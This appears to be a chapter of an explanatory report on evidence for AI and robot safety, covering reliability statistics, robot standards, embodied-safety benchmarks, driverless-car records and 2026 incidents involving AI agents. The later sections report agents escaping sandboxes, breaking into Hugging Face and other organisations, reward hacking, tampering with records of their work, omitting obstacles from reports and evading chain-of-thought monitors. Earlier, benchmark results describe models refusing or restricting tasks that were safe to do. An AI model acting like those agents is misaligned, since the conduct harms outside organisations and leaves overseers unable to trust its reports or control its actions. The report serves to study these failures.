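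A company can also release a system to a few people first and to more as its record grows. Littlewood and Strigini suggested looser requirements early in a system's life, with an open decision about how much risk is acceptable, and Kalra and Paddock called for regulations designed to change with the technology. But if each stage doubles the total experience so far, someone with no other evidence should expect an even chance of the first failure at every stage. That may be tolerable if the failure is a broken plate, but staged release offers little protection against a disaster so large that even one is unacceptable.

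Past success with similar products is limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. If a development team has succeeded in all n of its attempts and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that its next product succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far below what aviation demands. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that similarity for software. Engineers can make the assumption safer by keeping designs simple and changing only a little at a time, but a superintelligence would be extremely complex and would do things that no earlier system could.

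Redundancy protects very well against worn-out parts but less well against software errors. Suppose three programs vote on every answer, and each is wrong once in a million inputs. If their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether errors are unrelated by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

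Several versions voting together are still more reliable than one, but a modest test can't show how much more. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would conclude that the combined system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Copies of the same AI model would gain even less from voting because they share weaknesses.

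The most practical protection is a simple safety mechanism around the complex controller, such as a limiter that cuts in when a robot's arm pushes too hard. Engineers can show that the limiter fails at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act by running 3,000 bench trials without a failure. If all the dangerous errors in the household example involve excessive force, a limiter with that failure rate would reduce uncontrolled errors among a million robots from 20,000 a day to 20. The evidence also remains valid after updates to the neural network, as long as the limiter stays the same, and a mechanism this small may be simple enough for a formal proof.

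The calculation assumes that the limiter's failures are unrelated to the controller's errors, an assumption that would no longer hold if the controller learned to work around the limiter. A limiter can also guard only against dangers it can measure. It can detect force, but not that the robot is holding a knife.

### What the safety standards cover

International safety standards for robots deal mainly with hazards from the machine itself. They cover topics such as physical contact and functional safety, meaning that the parts of the control system that protect people work when needed. Three standards matter most here.

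| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Homes, and the risks of a robot that moves around | Part 2 revised in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical robots | 2014 edition; replacement in final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Homes and places open to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |

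ISO 13482 is the main standard for household robots. The draft of its new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements according to the conditions in which a robot may touch a person. In industry, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated the force and pressure limits from an earlier specification for robots that work beside people, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*.

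Walking robots need separate rules because cutting the power, the usual way to make a machine safe, can make them fall over. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, noted that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address this hazard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap, but only for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. Companies could therefore sell humanoids to households for years before even the industrial standard is ready.

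Meeting a standard does not establish a failure rate either. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software. But it includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that the engineers who relied on IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following it proved about a system's dependability.

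### Safe contact and safe judgment

A robot can stay within every limit on force and speed and still endanger a two-year-old by gently putting a knife down beside the child. None of the scopes of the three robot standards mentions a test of whether the robot would recognize this danger and avoid it.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, separated this kind of judgment from physical skill by pairing safe and dangerous tasks that need much the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stovetop. The team trained four vision-language-action models on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at those, they also got better at carrying out the dangerous ones, and the same happened with a real robot arm. A clumsy robot may therefore build up a good safety record only because it fails at dangerous tasks, and that record will be weak evidence of safety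 once its skills improve.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. They used a second AI model to monitor the robot and block dangerous actions, but it did not block dangers it failed to recognise. They also trained robots on examples of refusal, but the robots learned superficial cues that stopped working when a safe task and a dangerous one looked or sounded alike.

Task success can hide unsafe behaviour, even when the task is harmless. In simulated tests, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) recorded robots that briefly hit something too hard or knocked something out of place while completing their task.

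General-purpose models have more knowledge of everyday dangers than these robot controllers. In 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* tested such models on scenarios based on injury records. It also tested them on pictures in which they had to avoid pointing to objects that a robot's safety rules excluded. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model of the time, including GPT-5, broke such rules in at least 30% of cases.

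*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader test that covers the models of autumn 2026. It gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. In each task, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or continue with precautions. In the sequences, it could also try to recover from a failure or call a person. To get full marks, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a suitable next action.

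| | Claude Opus 5.5, single images | Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | GPT-6 Astra, single images | GPT-6 Astra, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 56.1% | 61.5% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| Agreed to a harmful request | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Went ahead when it should have held back or taken precautions | 4.6% | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Held back or added precautions when it could safely go ahead | 49.2% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 26.3% |

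Opus 5.5 had the best overall scores, but its zero failure rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The reported percentages imply that the single-image part contained about 280 harmful requests. By the 3/n rule, no failures in 280 attempts shows only that the true failure rate is probably below about 1%.

Many of the models' errors were unnecessary caution or a poorly chosen precaution, so the fully correct scores do not mean that the models were dangerous in more than 40% of cases. People would not score 100% either. When three experts labelled a sample of the single-image tasks without seeing the answers, their majority choice of response matched the official one 94% of the time. Opus 5.5 chose the right response in 73% of all single-image tasks. Nobody tested people on the complete task.

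In 4.6% of cases, Opus 5.5 went ahead without the caution it needed, which is the more worrying kind of error. If a household robot met two situations a day that called for such caution (an invented figure), at that rate it would make this error about every 11 days. Most of these errors would probably harm nobody, but such a robot is much closer to the one that makes a dangerous error every 50 days than to one most families would accept.

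The test used AI-generated images and no real robots, so the rates in actual homes could be higher or lower. GPT-5 also graded the explanations and proposed actions, but when Cui and colleagues had other models regrade five systems' answers, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Making a model more cautious is fairly easy, but it also makes the model less useful. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, and in the test sequences it stopped agreeing to harmful requests or going ahead when it should have held back. But it also restricted 72% of the tasks it could have done safely. It handed 56% of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7%, so a robot that relied on it would need somebody nearby for much of the day.

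## What have driverless cars shown about safe operation in public?

Driverless taxis provide by far the most evidence on how autonomous machines behave around people who never agreed to be near them. The taxis share the street with everyone who uses it, including drunk drivers and children, while household robot trials involve a few families who volunteered.

### From desert races to paid rides

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. No vehicle got further than eight miles. Five finished a similar course in 2005, and six completed a mock city course with traffic in 2007. Google hired some of the leading engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

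In October 2018, California gave Waymo a permit to test cars without a driver (The Verge Today, 2018). Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

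Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated this growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported more than 500,000. If that figure was current in September 2026, the next doubling took well over a year. Other forecasts were also too early.

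| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within about five years (Sergey Brin, Google) | 2012 | Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020 |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year (Elon Musk) | 2019 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides began in 2025, with an employee in the car |
| A million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 (eWeek) | 2025 | More than 500,000 a week in September 2026 |

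Brin's prediction was off by only a few years, but driverless cars are still a tiny part of traffic. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or roughly one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

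| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Someone suffers any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo has to report even very slight contacts, while people never report many of their crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison with human drivers on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It estimates the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

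Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes never reported to police. This makes Waymo look only a little better. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's researchers did this analysis themselves, using methods from their peer-reviewed papers. IIHS independently checked Waymo's record for an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures,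 because companies are not required to disclose mileage and only Waymo does so.

Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes distracted people in old cars, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study cited by Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher comparison, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

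Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its cars have covered nearly 275 million miles, which would be enough to show a death rate below the 2013 national average if there had been no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove away. With one death, showing the same result would take about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around spring 2027 at its present pace. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

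The serious-injury figures are encouraging despite the small numbers. Allowing for chance, three crashes instead of 58 suggests a true reduction of between 85% and 99%. Deaths would probably fall too, unless the cars have a rare fault that tends to cause fatal crashes.

### Tesla and Cruise

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front seat. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Involved In 14 Crash Incidents Since Launch* reports that Tesla first offered rides without a monitor in January 2026, when Musk was aiming for the service to cover as much as half of the United States by the end of the year.

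By then, Tesla had reported 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles, a mileage estimate from the news site Electrek that Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* repeats. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, compared with one every 98,000 for Waymo. With so few crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000 because of chance alone, so the two companies' rates could be the same. But Tesla's safety monitors probably prevented some crashes, so its software may be worse than its record. Dagens also reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers, but the comparison is unfair because Tesla's count includes backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph.

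Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, a car designed to drive itself. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether that crash rate is high.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was once Waymo's main rival. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but a human driver would probably have wondered where she was before moving the car.

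California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A single crash exposed a serious flaw in the software, but Cruise's lack of candour was also a major reason the service ended.

### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

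Some of Waymo's most worrying failures barely affect its crash rate. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations of this rule by Waymo's cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and issued a formal recall the next month. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, says most of the school bus violations happened after the fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

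Waymo's cars also kept driving into roadworks after a recall. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides in July. Its cars then entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to Waymo's recall filing, as reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three of those were after Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November. California banned its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states.

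None of the 11 cars hit anyone, but that is weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. It shows only that the chance of hitting someone is probably below about a quarter, and the workers behind the cones would not accept a risk anywhere near that high.

In May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its cameras. When the way ahead cleared, the car drove off without a signal and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software had not kept following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

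These failures mostly came from misjudging what an unusual scene required, and better steering or braking would not have prevented them. The distinction between judgment and vehicle control also matters in a crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, and a Waymo car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Braking removed almost nine tenths of the car's kinetic energy. But NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

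A fleet has an advantage over human drivers because one software update can correct every car. All 4,488 cars in the November freeway recall had a temporary fix by the 11th. But the cars also share faults, and the school-bus and freeway cases show that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed one.

### The people behind driverless cars

Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote worker when they encounter something confusing, but the software keeps driving. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while remote staff were driving. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

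Advice from remote workers can also be wrong. According to Head Topics, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then moved on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

Remote staff may also be unable to keep up when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo said its software could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and the outage caused a surge of requests. Enough staff for an ordinary day may therefore be far too few for an emergency.

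### A small world that grows slowly

The engineering body SAE International classes a car like Waymo's as Level 4, which means it drives without human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, and nobody has built one. The places and conditions approved for a Level 4 car are its operating domain.

Before Waymo opens a new city to the public, people drive around it to map it, and specialists then test the cars there. Expansion can also require approval from more than one regulator. The California Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area and a new vehicle in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the passenger safety plan for both nearly nine months later, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

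A company or regulator can also limit where driverless cars operate. Waymo stopped using flood-prone roads after one of its cars drove into deep water in San Antonio, and California banned its cars from freeways by changing the company's permit. Waymo could keep operating on ordinary streets because everyone could agree on what a freeway was and check whether its cars were on one.

These boundaries also limit what the safety data can show. The crash comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and none of the five cities in it gets much snow. Results for a single city can also be weak evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. The stronger evidence from other cities makes chance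 a less likely explanation, but only if the cars behave similarly in every city.

### From cars to general systems

Driverless cars show that an autonomous machine can share public space with millions of people and injure fewer of them than human drivers do. They also suggest that reaching this point takes a long time, since it took 13 years to go from DARPA's mock city course to a public service in one part of Arizona. In December 2025, one company's robots completed ten of Holson's chores. If household robots took another 13 years from then to reach a similarly limited public service, they would do so in 2038, after the near term has ended.

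A general system might learn much faster. Many of Waymo's failures involved things that such a system would already have learned from a vast body of text and images, such as what a line of cones means or why a police officer is standing in a junction, so it would not have to learn each city from nothing. But Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes in the EmbodiSafety test showed that knowledge does not guarantee good judgment. Faster learning also would not shorten the trial needed to measure rare harm.

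The analogy is too optimistic in other ways. Driving is a single kind of task, its risks can be measured per mile, and governments have recorded human crashes for decades. Nobody has a comparable rate for how often people cause serious harm while caring for an elderly parent or running an office. A car causes harm mainly by hitting something or getting in the way, while a general system could also leak a secret or order the wrong medicine. Stopping is usually safe for a car, despite the trouble it caused during the power cut, but a robot that stops halfway through lifting someone out of a bath may injure them.

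Developers could copy Waymo's approach by releasing a general system for one narrow job at a time and keeping a separate safety record for each. This would work best for jobs that have clear limits and where errors are frequent, minor and countable. But the system would still have abilities that the job did not need, so developers would also have to show that it would stay within that job.

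## How have the most capable AI agents behaved on real systems?

In 2026, AI agents from several companies went beyond their assigned jobs and entered other organisations' systems. In the most serious case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI did not find out for more than a week.

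### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit a security flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden code, or flag. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards, also took part.

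*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. These included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Any statement here about what the agents believed or wanted comes from that text. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say the report notes every important removal.

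OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way, so hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

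In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, citing court documents, reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath. The agents also used a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and someone's account at another service.

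Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to agents that had set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this |
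| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared service during a test | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got out again and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and contacted Hugging Face |

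The events of May are important because they happened during ordinary office and laboratory tasks, not security tests. The agents were still in training, though, and were not working for a customer. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. It tried to break into the shared service to get internet access. Another needed a missing protein file and left a note asking other agents for it.

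### Other tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then stopped external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company revealed a fourth case in September.

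According to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), Meta has also disclosed that an agent left a test environment and reached an outside organisation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, which the companies' disclosures do not. Cross reports that agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), which appears to describe the same tests, names Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models involved.

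Ten in 122 is 8%, but with so few runs, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. These were security evaluations, in which an agent's job is to find ways into computer systems, so the figure cannot be applied to everyday tasks such as booking a train, where such a rate would be alarming.

### Five cases, 80 cases or tens of thousands

Published counts of incidents vary widely. Cross counts five cases from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. METR had collected 44 incidents from major developers by May, but its list also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

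California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. He cites incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a repository of shared code. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and some cases involved employees' personal data.

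No court has tested these allegations, and the 80 alleged losses of control were not necessarily all successful break-ins. OpenAI says that it has published technical reports and added protections, and that the lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

The largest figure is from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Security teams often use "incident" for anything that needs a closer look, so most of these may turn out to be harmless. Without a shared definition, a company that searches thoroughly for problems and reports them all will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

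People may also blame AI for unrelated failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. The US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence. But IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, and no evidence that AI agents were involved.

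### Broken tests, high scores and ignored limits

Faulty test setups caused part of the trouble. OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks, and Kan and colleagues had found that unfair tasks are common in popular benchmarks. Anthropic's misconfigured tests let its models reach real companies. An agent in such a test could attack a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise, rather than out of defiance. Better tests would prevent both problems.

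Reinforcement learning may explain why an agent given an impossible task broke into a company instead of reporting that it could not finish. This training rewards cheating that the scorer does not detect, as well as real success. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

METR has found cheating in many models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) estimates that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden test cases. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard setup. A model that cheats openly will have a higher detected rate than one that cheats just as often but hides it.

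OpenAI's training may have made the July attack more likely. The research model had learned to persist when it met an obstacle, which is useful when a program will not run but dangerous when the obstacle is a security barrier. OpenAI had also trained it while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet, so training may have rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the attack.

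The most worrying cause is that agents ignored limits they understood. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help other agents cheat. At least 20% of the agents in their sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. The agents wanted to fool the scoring software, and the investigators saw no reasoning about deceiving people, but a falsified record would mislead a human reader just as well.

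Waymo's cars mostly failed by misjudging a scene, but many of the agents at OpenAI understood their situation well enough to describe what was wrong with the attack. More knowledge would not have stopped these agents, and they could have done more damage if they had been more skilled.

The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to take part. The conditions for misbehaviour were therefore unusual, but few of the agents that encountered them held back. A test that started each agent alone would probably have missed this behaviour,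 because most of the attackers joined only after finding others already taking part.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. In August it paused some of its other training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in another training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Two hours is a long time for software that took over much of a company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours, so a monitor that raises an alarm without stopping the agent offers limited protection.

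OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

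OpenAI had resumed training, with internet access cut off, by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Cutting off access is a sensible precaution during training, but it cannot protect the public from the finished product, because much of what customers want from an agent requires the internet.

The new model does not clearly fix what was wrong with GPT-6.1. According to its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such an omission might be minor in a slide deck, but it could cause serious harm in a care home if a robot reported giving out the evening medicines without mentioning that one resident had refused hers.

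OpenAI also rates its models' dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same cybersecurity rating, is rated High for biological and chemical risks, and is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. These ratings measure what a model can do, so a model could become much better behaved without its rating changing. But an agent with a Critical rating can do far more damage when it misbehaves.

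Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other outside organisations access to its internal models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI can still withhold material, and Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

### How often does it happen in normal use?

OpenAI argues that the July conditions differed from those its customers meet. The models lacked the safeguards of the released products, and its technical report says those safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. This is a fair point about the released models, but the sandbox was also a safeguard, and it failed to contain the misbehaving agents even though it was switched on and designed for that purpose.

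Some evidence comes from ordinary work. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, and when the job could not read its files, the model found stored login details and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited use by the company's own staff. The company's earlier tests had not revealed these failures. OpenAI paused access, then restored it with closer monitoring and more control for users.

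Such cases show that unsanctioned actions also happen outside security tests, but not how often. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rate is low. But OpenAI's newer *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

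Whether halving the rate is enough depends on the starting rate and on how much people use the agents. OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of interactions with agents inside the company, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. If one interaction in a million led to a serious unsanctioned action (an invented rate), 10 million interactions would produce ten such actions. Halving the rate would reduce that to five, but doubling use would bring it back to ten.

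The improvement is also uneven. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the largest gains came in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. In one of these, misbehaviour fell from 55.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with Astra. In another, how often the model followed bad instructions from a message board fell from 52% to zero. In realistic work environments, misbehaviour fell only by a factor of two or three. This could be because OpenAI fixed the particular behaviour that had embarrassed it more thoroughly than the underlying tendency, or because Astra recognises such tests and behaves better in them.

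OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Earlier, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors, although mostly when researchers had told it to try. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is getting better at avoiding detection. According to thezvi, monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can, for now, still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

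## Could a system far more capable than its overseers be kept safe?

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could work out most of what had happened by reading what OpenAI's agents had written. The overseers of a superintelligence could not count on doing the same, because it would be better than they are at breaking into computers, arguing and predicting what people will notice. They would need reasons to trust it that do not depend on outwitting it.

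### What greater intelligence would fix

More intelligent systems should make fewer mistakes, such as misreading a drug label in a care home. But a care-home robot trained to maximize a score for quiet nights would become more dangerous as it became more intelligent, because it would also get better at persuading the night staff that residents needed the sedatives it gave them.

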